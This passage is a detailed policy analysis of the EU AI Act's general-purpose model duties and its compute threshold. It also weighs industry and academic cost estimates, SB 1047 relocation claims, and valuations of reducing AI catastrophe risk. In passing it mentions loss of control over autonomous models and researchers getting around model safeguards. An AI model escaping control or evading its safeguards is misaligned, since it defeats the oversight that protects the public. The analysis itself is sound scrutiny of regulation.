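Once the Parliament and the Council have each amended a proposal, they negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues. The Council settled its version of the AI Act in late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council wanted the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose AI, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment.

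The Parliament preferred to write the duties into the Act. On 11 May 2023, two of its committees agreed on obligations for "foundation models", then the usual term for large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, described this as perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. According to TIME, the version the full Parliament approved in June covered all foundation models, regardless of their expected impact.

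Negotiators seemed close to agreeing on a tiered approach at the trilogue of 24 October, with stricter duties for the most powerful models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Spain, which was leading the talks for the Council, circulated a draft in early November. France, Germany and Italy then called for what Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, described as "mandatory self-regulation". A Parliament official called their proposal "a declaration of war". The three governments wanted to add sanctions only after systematic breaches of voluntary codes and a "proper" impact assessment of the failures, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported.

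The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 kept binding duties in two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

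### A promise with large exceptions

The three institutions had already agreed how to handle changes like these. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for an Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Regulation* (2015) contains the text that became the Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making in April 2016. The Parliament and the Council carry out impact assessments of their "substantial amendments" when they consider this "appropriate and necessary for the legislative process", and each decides for itself what counts as substantial. The Commission may also add to its own assessment, on its own initiative or at the others' invitation, but it must take account of the need to avoid undue delay.

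These conditions are so loose that neither institution clearly broke the agreement by adding the duties without an assessment. The agreement also states that assessments must not "prejudice the legislator's capacity to propose amendments", which gives lawmakers a further defence.

Richard Corbett, a former British member of the Parliament, mentions in *Council use of impact assessments* that the Council assessed its changes to a directive on batteries before 2016. The Commission's claim that the Council has never assessed its own major amendments is therefore slightly too strong. However, there is no sign that the Council or the Parliament published an assessment of the general-purpose AI duties. The Parliament could probably have had one done, since its research service published a full study on AI liability the following year.

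### Speed against comparison

The main argument for going ahead without an assessment is that one would have taken too long. ChatGPT made the 2021 draft look out of date, and lawmakers hoped to finish by the end of 2023, ahead of the European elections. If preparation had taken another two years, as it did for the original proposal, there would have been no specific duties for the most capable models until at least 2026, and a new Parliament might have had other priorities. A demand for more analysis can also be a way to avoid regulation. The French, German and Italian plan postponed sanctions until companies had repeatedly broken their codes of conduct, which is a poor way to deal with a harm that may happen only once.

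This is a good reason to avoid a two-year study, but it doesn't explain why there was no official analysis at all. Seven months passed between the committees' text and the deal, and the Commission now promises a short analysis within three months for urgent proposals. Such an analysis could have compared the Parliament's rules for every foundation model, the tiered approach and self-regulation. These options differ greatly in how many developers they cover and in what happens to a developer that ignores the rules. Another 20 months passed before the duties applied, enough time to study whether the boundary between the two tiers was in the right place.

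### The 10^25 threshold

That boundary depends mainly on training compute. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The American threshold is ten times higher. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The provider can still argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones or safe for some other reason. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

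*General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a 2025 Q&A page from the European Commission, says the threshold is meant to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. This is a reason to set it near the frontier, but it doesn't show that 10^25 is better than 10^24 or 10^26. When the page appeared, more than a year after negotiators had chosen the number, the Commission's Joint Research Centre was still studying how to classify such models.

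Just before the deal, proposed thresholds still ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, according to *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from the AI governance non-profit The Future Society. The Future Society counted ten private-sector models above 10^24 FLOP, two above 10^25 and none above 10^26, so even in the upper part of the range, the choice made a large difference to how many existing models would be covered.

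The Commission can correct a badly chosen threshold, but it will have to keep updating it as training compute grows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says frontier training compute doubles about every six months, or grows tenfold every 20 months. It cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly, and notes that the Act has no formula for automatic updates.

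The number of models above the threshold has grown quickly. In July 2024 there was one officially reported model and perhaps a handful of others, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). By April 2025 there were about 30. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the total for the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
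|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Kumar did this work as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation where Manning also worked. They first projected the total computing power used for AI, which they expected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and they acknowledge that the weights are subjective. They then assumed that developers would spend 30 to 40 percent of the total on training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models using the pattern in data from 2017 to 2023.

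The forecast differs from a count of the models that the EU will regulate because it includes models that developers may never offer in Europe, such as some Chinese ones, and leaves out modified versions that could count as new models. The underlying database also covers only notable models, so the true number above the threshold could be higher.

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with little growth. This would fit the Act's definition better, because the definition covers the most advanced models at any given time. A fixed threshold makes more sense if a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2024 is just as dangerous in 2028. An assessment could have set out this choice and the staff the Commission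 would need in each case.

### The cost for a model just above the threshold

The Future Society also made the most detailed early estimate of what the duties might cost. The estimate covered the Parliament's June 2023 text, which The Future Society considered the strictest proposal, and drew on public data, expert interviews and compliance costs in other industries. The memo names no funder. The Future Society was not a neutral source, since it used the result to argue for stricter rules than negotiators were considering.

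For a model at 10^25 FLOP, its assumptions give the following costs.

| Task | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | Five extra people for four months | €483,000 |
| External evaluation | About €92,000 each, with a 50% chance of needing a second | €138,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | The same for a model of any size | €360,000 |
| Total | | €981,000 |

The Future Society compared this with an investment of €234.5 million, made up of €192.2 million for chips and other hardware, €41.4 million for a year of staff and €0.9 million for energy:

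€981,000 / €234.5 million ≈ 0.42 percent

The share falls to 0.07 percent for a model at 10^26 FLOP and rises to 1.34 percent at 10^24. Some of the assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries, make compliance look more expensive than it would be for a European company. The figure for documentation and quality management comes from the Commission's 2021 assessment, where it applied to ordinary high-risk systems.

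The result depends heavily on the €234.5 million. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the hardware as an investment in one model, because it thought raising this capital was the real obstacle for developers. But a developer can use the same chips to train the next model, or rent them. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the threshold costs "tens of millions of Euros". If the cost is €30 million, the same compliance work comes to 3.3 percent of that.

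That share will probably rise as computing gets cheaper. In one of the forecasts that Kumar and Manning use, chips become 1.65 times more efficient each year. If chip prices stayed the same, a €30 million training run would cost about €6.7 million three years later, and €981,000 would be almost 15 percent of that. The cost of the duties would still be negligible for companies at the frontier, but a fixed threshold would increasingly apply to smaller developers, for whom the cost would not be negligible.

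The estimate also leaves out costs that could be much larger. It covers finding problems but not fixing them, and it has no separate figure for protecting a model against a well-equipped thief. If an evaluation delayed the release of a model that would earn €100 million a year by one month, the developer would lose or postpone about €8.3 million in revenue, more than eight times the total in the table. The Future Society assumed that companies already did much of the safety work, which is reasonable for some developers but much less so for a newcomer.

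Multiplying €981,000 by the forecast of 103 to 306 models gives a total of roughly €100 million to €300 million by the end of 2028. This estimate is very crude, since larger models cost more to evaluate and some models will never be offered in Europe, but it suggests that the direct cost is similar to the €100 million to €500 million that the Commission estimated for high-risk systems. None of these calculations includes a benefit. A share of 0.42 percent shows that a developer can easily afford the duties, but the money would be wasted if the duties prevented no harm.

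### The code of practice and systemic risk

The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2024 and 2025 with comments from about 1,000 participants. Companies do not have to sign the code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

There is little evidence on what the code costs. Under the Act's recitals, the commitments for all general-purpose models should not impose "an excessive cost" on small companies, but the recitals give no figure. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, a summary for developers, lists simpler compliance and greater legal certainty among the advantages of following the code. If that is right, the code could save companies money relative to the correct baseline, which is the cost of designing their own method and persuading the Commission to accept it. The Future Society's estimate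 is little help here because it predates the code by more than a year and a half.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Its examples include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of autonomous models. The code is more specific and requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Officials had used "systemic" very differently in the 2021 assessment, to describe gradual damage to courts and democracy.

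Neither the Act nor the code gives a number for "large-scale", whereas California's SB 53 sets thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. No EU institution appears to have published the probability of these harms, the expected loss, or an estimate of how much the duties would reduce either. A law does not need to contain such figures, but there would normally be an impact assessment where readers could look for them.

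Under the code, developers set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. This has some advantages because developers know their models better than officials do. But a developer would bear only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe, so it may accept more risk than the public would.

### The analysis behind the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to make the Act easier to apply. The main amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay matters little for catastrophic harm because the duties for the most capable models already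 applied.

Officials did not carry out a full impact assessment of the amendments, which they described as technical. They put their analysis in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which covers the whole digital package and includes estimates for the AI amendments.

| Measure | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone high-risk rules until standards are ready | 34% × (€100–500 million + €100 million) | €68–204 million |
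| End companies' duty to ensure AI literacy | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.8 million |
| Simplify documents for mid-sized companies | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| End registration of exempt systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €0.1 million |
| Move some supervision to the EU's AI Office | 62 fewer staff × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Total | | €297–433 million |

More than half of the total comes from AI literacy, the duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they work with. Officials noted that the 2021 assessment did not cover this duty because the Parliament and the Council added it during the negotiations. The officials' figure of €1,000 per company is their own guess at an upper limit. They did not make a similar calculation for the duties on general-purpose models, which the negotiators also added.

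The figure of 34 percent is the expected increase in costs if companies have to comply without standards. It comes from a survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. Twenty percent of them expected an increase of more than 80 percent, 13 percent expected 50 to 80 percent, and 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent. The other 40 percent gave no figure. Using 80 percent for the top group and the middle of the other two ranges gives:

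20% × 80 + 13.3% × 65 + 26.7% × 35 ≈ 34

This calculation is valid only if the companies that gave no figure expected no increase. Excluding them would raise the average to about 57 percent and the estimated saving by two-thirds. The percentages also suggest that only 15 or 30 companies answered the question.

The new calculation also errs in the opposite direction by treating the 2021 assessment's estimate of the total cost by 2025, €100 million to €500 million, as a cost per year. The table adds the resulting saving to others that continue indefinitely, although this saving would last only until the standards were ready. There is also a small arithmetic error. Officials meant to count only the 41 percent of mid-sized companies that use AI, but their stated assumptions give about 520 companies, not 1,250.

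Critics objected more to the procedure than to the Commission's estimates. I-Com (2026), an Italian think tank, wanted a full assessment to quantify the trade-offs between efficiency and social effects. The Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin thought the package made substantive changes without a proper assessment of their impact. The final law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so the EU again adopted measures that the Commission's November analysis had not covered.

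Officials discussed the downside of delaying protection but put no monetary value on it. They accepted that the delay could postpone the benefits for fundamental rights and "slightly delay" those for society. They judged the delay for rights proportionate because applying the rules on time might be impossible or extremely costly. This is a reasonable point, since rules that companies cannot follow protect few people. But officials also expected no change in the Act's effect on safety, because the same systems would eventually have to meet the same requirements. If those requirements prevent accidents, a 16-month delay would allow accidents that they would have prevented in that time.

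Consumer groups and others also warned that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance, but officials did not estimate this effect either. The 2021 assessment gave them little to work from because it had not quantified the Act's benefits. Without figures for the harms of delay, the same method would have made a ten-year delay look better than one of 16 months.

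## Cost estimates from industry groups and the replies to them

In the summer of 2021, a few months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, news outlets reported an estimate that the Act could cost Europe's economy $36 billion. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the US think tank ITIF, had produced the estimate using inputs from the Commission's own consultants, who then publicly disowned the result.

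### The Center's three figures

In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the press release for the Center's report, Mueller claimed that compliance would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years and €10.9 billion a year by 2025. He also claimed that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent and that a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000 to comply.

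The first figure is easy to reproduce. Renda and colleagues had estimated that a developer starting from nothing would spend 17.22 percent of a system's value on compliance. They also had two forecasts of AI investment in the EU, and thought the higher one more likely. Adding up its values for 2021 to 2025 and applying the percentage gives:

€15.5 + 22.2 + 32.0 + 46.0 + 66.3 billion ≈ €182 billion

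€182 billion × 17.22% ≈ €31.3 billion

The lower forecast would have given €13.6 billion. The same method gives €11.4 billion for 2025, not €10.9 billion, so Mueller may have used slightly different inputs.

The press release gives no calculation for the 20 percent fall in investment. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported it as a loss of €10.9 billion, the same amount as the yearly compliance cost, so Mueller may have mistakenly counted money spent on compliance as lost investment. If each system costs 17 percent more, a firm with a fixed budget can afford about 15 percent fewer of them. Investment could fall further only if some firms abandoned projects altogether, but those firms would then have no compliance costs. If investment fell by 20 percent, the five-year bill would be about €25 billion.

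The €400,000 is the top of a range for one-off costs plus a year of upkeep:

€330,050 + €71,400 = €401,450

Mueller added that this would take about 40 percent of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million, which implies a profit margin of 10 percent. The 40 percent applies only to the first year, and upkeep would take about 7 percent of profits in later years.

### The consultants' reply

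*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from CEPS, the think tank that led the consultants' study, identifies two errors in the €31 billion estimate. The main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10 percent of AI systems, and the 17 percent figure does not account for what companies already do. Correcting the first error reduces the estimate to €3.1 billion, and correcting both reduces it to €2.4 billion.

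CEPS is clearly right about the first error, but the deduction for existing practice is less solid. Renda and colleagues ranked industries by how much data they use, assuming that data-heavy companies already do some of what the Act requires. They assumed that the IT industry would save half the cost and that transport would initially save only about 6 percent. The average saving rises from 9 percent at the start to 36 percent in 2025, largely because they expected other industries to catch up with IT after the law took effect. Learning to comply may well make compliance cheaper, but companies wouldn't have done it without the law.

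Even with the full 36 percent deduction, bringing a system into compliance costs €18,629, or 11 percent of its value, nearly three times the Commission's estimate of €6,000 to €7,000. The assumed wage of €32 an hour may also be too low. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, criticised it, and most of the experts at the consultants' own workshop had called it unrepresentative of AI salaries. Doubling the wage would raise the cost before the deduction from 17 to about 24 percent of the system's value. This affects the total cost much less than whether the Act covers a tenth of all systems or all of them.

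CEPS's reply also leaves out the cost of an outside check, which the study put at €16,800 to €23,000 per system. Including this for every high-risk system brings the five-year total to €4.4 billion. That is probably too high, because the Commission's proposal let most developers of stand-alone systems do the check themselves, but it is still only a seventh of the Center's estimate.

Mueller made a good point when he told Tech Monitor that if companies already met the requirements, this "undermines the need for the law in the first place". A Commission official replied that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. That position makes sense if a minority of careless companies cause most of the harm.

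The €31 billion was projected to accumulate by 2025. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so anything companies spent on them by 2025 was early preparation. The figure still appears in the title of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine that cites a 2025 study.

### Quality management systems

A quality management system is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. The Act requires one from companies that provide high-risk AI, but not from those that only use it. The Center's press release applied the €400,000 figure to firms that "deploy" high-risk AI, which would include a shop that buys hiring software.

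According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*, Mueller said his figure included the cost of a quality management system. Commission staff had left this cost out because most companies making AI already had such a system, and called including it "misleading". The €31 billion estimate can be reproduced without this cost, so the disagreement seems to affect only the €400,000 estimate.

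That figure comes from Koen Cobbaert, a medical software expert at Philips, who described a firm with 100 employees launching one product. Six of the 11 respondents to a survey at the workshop found his numbers the most realistic. CEPS objected that Mueller had probably added two of the study's figures together, but the study itself gives €401,450 as the top of its range for a firm of this size. Mueller's mistake was applying that figure to a business with at most 50 employees. Renda and colleagues scaled the costs by treating about half of most items as fixed. The last row of the table applies their method to a smaller firm.

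| Employees | First-year cost without an existing quality system | First-year cost with one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €189,000–246,000 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €159,000–202,000 |
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €136,000–167,000 |

According to the table, a 50-person firm that already has a quality system would face about €97,000 to €140,000 in new costs, mostly for audits, information security and product documents. This excludes the €62,400 of yearly upkeep that such companies would spend anyway. The figures contradict the Commission official, who told Tech Monitor that companies with a quality system would have no additional costs.

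It is also doubtful that most companies already have a quality system. Makers of medical devices usually do, but a start-up that screens job applicants may not. The study reports that many software companies had to certify a quality system for the first time under the EU's medical device rules. Every 1,000 firms of 50 people that have to build one from scratch would add between €216 million and €319 million in the first year. The Commission estimated €100 million to €500 million for the whole market, so leaving these costs out could make a large difference.

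Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, point out that the Commission used the consultants' study as its main source but deliberately excluded some of the study's cost categories. They say the two documents therefore have to be treated separately, and that the Center failed to do this when Mueller attributed the consultants' numbers to the Commission. The exclusions also mean that the Commission's total is lower partly because of what it chose to count.

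Haataja and Bryson were independent of both sides, though not entirely neutral. Haataja runs Saidot, which sells AI governance software, and Bryson is a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin. In *Reflections on the EU's AI Act* (2022), they "applaud" the Act overall and repeat the Commission's estimate of the high-risk share.

### How many systems are high-risk

Mueller defended his total by arguing that the industries on the Act's high-risk list, such as education, finance and health, make up about 35 percent of the economy. CEPS answered that the Act covers only particular applications in these industries. In education, it covers software that grades students or decides who is admitted, but not a timetable app. Even if Mueller were right about the 35 percent, his method would give €11 billion, not €31 billion.

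But the 10 percent was also an assumption, and Renda and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew the real share. Better evidence came later from a group that wanted fewer systems on the high-risk list. In *AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, and its partners asked 113 start-ups in six countries to classify their main product. About a third chose high-risk. According to the French trade publication ActuIA, another 15 percent were unsure, which explains the survey's published range of 33 to 50 percent.

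These answers probably overstate the share. The questionnaire described high-risk AI as including "certain areas of usage", such as education and employment, which could have led respondents to make the same mistake CEPS found in Mueller's argument. A third of the start-ups hadn't looked at the Act before, and the survey did not test whether respondents understood it. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) notes that classifying a system takes legal, technical and domain expertise. Start-ups are also not typical of all businesses that use AI.

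When experts classified AI systems themselves, they still found that more than 15 percent were high-risk. In appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), 18 percent of systems were high-risk and 40 percent were unclear, so the true share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) covers 641 systems, many of them classified by researchers at the University of Kaiserslautern. Almost three in ten were high-risk and about one in ten were unclear. Only about one in ten matched the Act's list of sensitive uses, and most of the other high-risk systems were products already covered by EU safety law, particularly medical devices. The sample is not representative, and the classifications predate an exemption for systems that fall within the listed uses but pose little risk.

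The following totals use the higher investment forecast for 2021 to 2025 and exclude outside checks and quality systems.

| High-risk share | Gross cost | Cost after the study's deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |
| 33% | €10.3 billion | €8.0 billion |
| 50% | €15.7 billion | €12.1 billion |
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |

For the 2021 draft, a share of 20 to 30 percent seems more likely than 10 percent and would put the cost after the deduction at roughly €5 billion to €7 billion. The share under the final law is still uncertain. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were open for comment in draft until 23 July 2026.

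The investment forecast is another weak point. The OECD estimates AI investment in the EU at about €257 billion in 2023, eight times the €32 billion in the forecast, but 41 percent of the OECD figure is spending on skills. Applying 17 percent to the €257 billion would give a cost of €44 billion for a single year. That result would be meaningless because Renda and colleagues calculated the percentage for one piece of software, and the OECD figure includes training courses and data centres.

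### SB 1047 and the threat to leave California

The California Chamber of Commerce published its main economic argument against SB 1047 in August 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024) concludes that the bill would cause "substantial portions" of the state's AI-related industries to close or move away.

The consultants show that California has a lot to lose. It had 32 of the 50 private AI companies that Forbes considered most promising, and AI start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area received $27.4 billion in funding in 2023, just over half of the world total. For jobs and taxes, the consultants used the official industry category that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies in that category employed 111,259 people in California in 2023 and paid them $24.0 billion, an average of $215,968 each. The consultants estimate that these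 employees paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax, assuming that all of them filed as single.

That category covers research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, apart from nanotechnology and biotechnology. It includes many laboratories that do no AI work, and it probably excludes Google and Meta, whose main businesses are classified elsewhere. SB 1047 applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model. If the covered companies in this category had 5,000 employees in California, they would account for less than 5 percent of its jobs and about $84 million of the tax.

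Encina Advisors also reports that the state's capital gains tax revenue rose from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, and calls this a 32 percent increase, when it is actually about 132 percent. The consultants concede that AI companies produced only part of this revenue.

An estimate of the bill's effect would need at least two numbers:

Tax lost = tax from companies the bill covers × share of it that leaves because of the bill

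The consultants give a figure that is far too broad for the first and no figure for the second, so their study measures the size of an exposed industry rather than the effect of a bill. They acknowledge that the loss is difficult to quantify, yet state without qualification that companies will leave.

The consultants argued that legal uncertainty would lead AI companies to relocate. It was unclear whether the $100 million threshold included salaries, data or earlier training runs, so start-ups could not be sure that they were exempt. Larger developers might be unable to promise that a model was safe, because researchers kept finding ways around safeguards. Other states already had AI companies and workers, so moving there would be cheaper than moving abroad. The point about the threshold is reasonable, although the consultants took it from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that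 opposed the bill.

Senator Wiener's main reply was that SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. This is a strong objection, because a company that moved to Texas would still have to comply unless it gave up its California customers. A company might still leave because it expected more such laws, or keep a product out of the state, but Encina Advisors did not estimate either effect. Supporters also argued that the threshold exempted small companies.

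SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but it is a poor test of the prediction because it lacks the ban on releasing dangerous models that caused much of the uncertainty. A rise in AI jobs in California would not prove the consultants wrong either, since the industry might have grown even faster without the law. A fair test would compare the covered developers' hiring in California before and after the law with their hiring in other states and with hiring by AI companies too small for the law's duties to apply.

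### Harm, benefits and low-cost claims

The Center's three figures do not account for any harm that the Act might prevent. The unquantified effects that ITIF mentions in the report's introduction are all further costs, such as lost investment and entrepreneurs moving abroad. The Commission complained to Tech Monitor that the Center had ignored the value of public trust and legal certainty. Mueller replied that there was no evidence that a lack of trust was holding back European AI. His reply was reasonable, given how much the Commission relied on opinion surveys, but it doesn't justify leaving injuries and discrimination out of the estimates.

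Encina Advisors mentions critical harm only as something a developer might be liable for. The consultants cite research showing that attackers can get past the safeguards of several leading models, and treat it as a reason companies could not comply, though it is also a reason to want the bill. Both industry studies omit catastrophic harm from their economic case.

The start-up survey includes one case in which regulation could prevent a benefit. A small healthcare company was developing software to warn doctors of dangerous pressure in patients' brains. Certification under existing medical device rules would already cost it €300,000 to €400,000, after a wait of about 12 months, and the company was considering a switch to music and other creative work because of the AI Act. If it switched, some patients might be worse off. One interview can't show how often this happens, and Liebl and Klein's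 figures on withdrawal are inconsistent. Their summary puts the share of start-ups considering leaving the EU or giving up AI at 16 percent, while the detailed results put it at about 12 percent. Another 16 percent expected the Act to help them.

Supporters' claims of low costs have received less scrutiny. CEPS publicly corrected the Center for going far above its estimates, but did not mention in its reply that the Commission's cost per system was far below them. The claim that SB 1047 was "not onerous" relied partly on developers' own accounts of their procedures. The Center's high figure came from applying a percentage to too much investment. The Future Society put costs for general-purpose models too low because it divided by a total that included the full price of reusable hardware.

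## Academic estimates of what reducing AI catastrophe risk is worth

Neither the official assessments described so far nor the industry studies put a monetary value on preventing a catastrophe. Several academics have tried to, mostly with the values governments already use for road safety and air pollution. Their estimates range from a few hundred million dollars a year to most of the world's consumption, partly because the academics ask different questions.

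### A $400 billion package against three risks

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask whether the US government should fund ten years of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. They want an argument that holds even for people who place no value on future generations, because counting everyone who might ever live could justify enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and they think voters would never accept that.

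They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next hundred years at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Treating the three as independent gives:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 percent per century, or about 1.85 percent per decade

If such an event kills 5 billion of 9 billion people, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley judge that the package would cut the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. They value that reduction as follows:

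0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million Americans ≈ 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The $7 million value of a statistical life is the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and the 7 percent discount rate is the highest in the White House guidance. The calculation also assumes that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the protection only at the end of the decade. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion.

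| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit divided by $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points, $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| The same, only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| The same as the first row, but $100,000 per healthy year of life | $412 billion | 1.03 |
| 0.5 points, $7 million per life, 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life, 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

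Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points the better estimate. The third row supports their case least. It uses $50,000 per healthy year of life, a value US analysts often use to judge medical treatments, and at that value a 0.1-point reduction makes the package worth only $206 billion. They reply that the $50,000 figure dates from the 1990s and has no principled basis.

Most of the package is for pandemics. Its itemised cost is $319.6 billion, rounded up to $400 billion, and about $300 billion of that pays for vaccines, protective equipment, disease monitoring and similar measures. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. The pandemic spending may pay for itself even if the risk of extinction is ignored. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more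 than the measures cost per year.

The AI spending has to be justified separately from the rest of the package. If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, $10 billion spent on AI safety breaks even by reducing it by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. That threshold is much easier to meet than the one for the whole package, and it makes a better case for spending on AI safety than the $646 billion total does.

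Critics have objected that a package that only just passes a cost-benefit test overall probably contains parts that would fail it. For example, if half of the money bought 80 percent of the protection, the first $200 billion would return $517 billion but the second would return only $129 billion. Shulman and Thornley can reply that their inputs are cautious, and that with a 0.5-point reduction in risk even the second half would easily pass. But both 0.1 and 0.5 are judgements. To defend the lower figure, they ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the current evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, which explains what the figure means but gives little reason to believe it.

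### Jones's share of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones looks for the best amount to spend rather than testing a given package. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He reasons that similar spending could make sense if AI is at least as dangerous.

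In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing risk for a period of about ten years. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or does not. The probability that it does depends on total spending, x:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α is how effective the spending is. Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on reducing it. His baseline assumes a risk of 1 percent, half of it removable, and a ξ of one half. He values a life at $10 million, about 180 times the average American's annual consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

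People should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the risk by just enough to be worth a dollar. For small amounts, the answer is approximately:

Best share of GDP ≈ W − 1/(ξT)

W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP, and T is the number of years in the period. In the baseline, W is 60 percent and the second term is 20 percent, so the approximation gives 40 percent of GDP. The approximation is inaccurate for amounts that large, and the exact solution is 15.8 percent.

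| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

The best share to spend falls both when effectiveness, ξ, drops to 0.2 and when it rises to 0.8. There is less reason to spend money that achieves little, and if money achieves a lot, society can stop spending sooner.

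Optimal spending is sometimes zero, because even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of protection. In the model, this happens when ξ × T × W is below 1. The baseline value is 3, so making the money five times less effective, or the risk ten times smaller, reduces optimal spending to zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent. With risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8 percent.

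These percentages depend on the ranges that Jones chose, so the fact that a third of the runs came out at zero does not mean there is a one-in-three chance that spending is pointless. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion as at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

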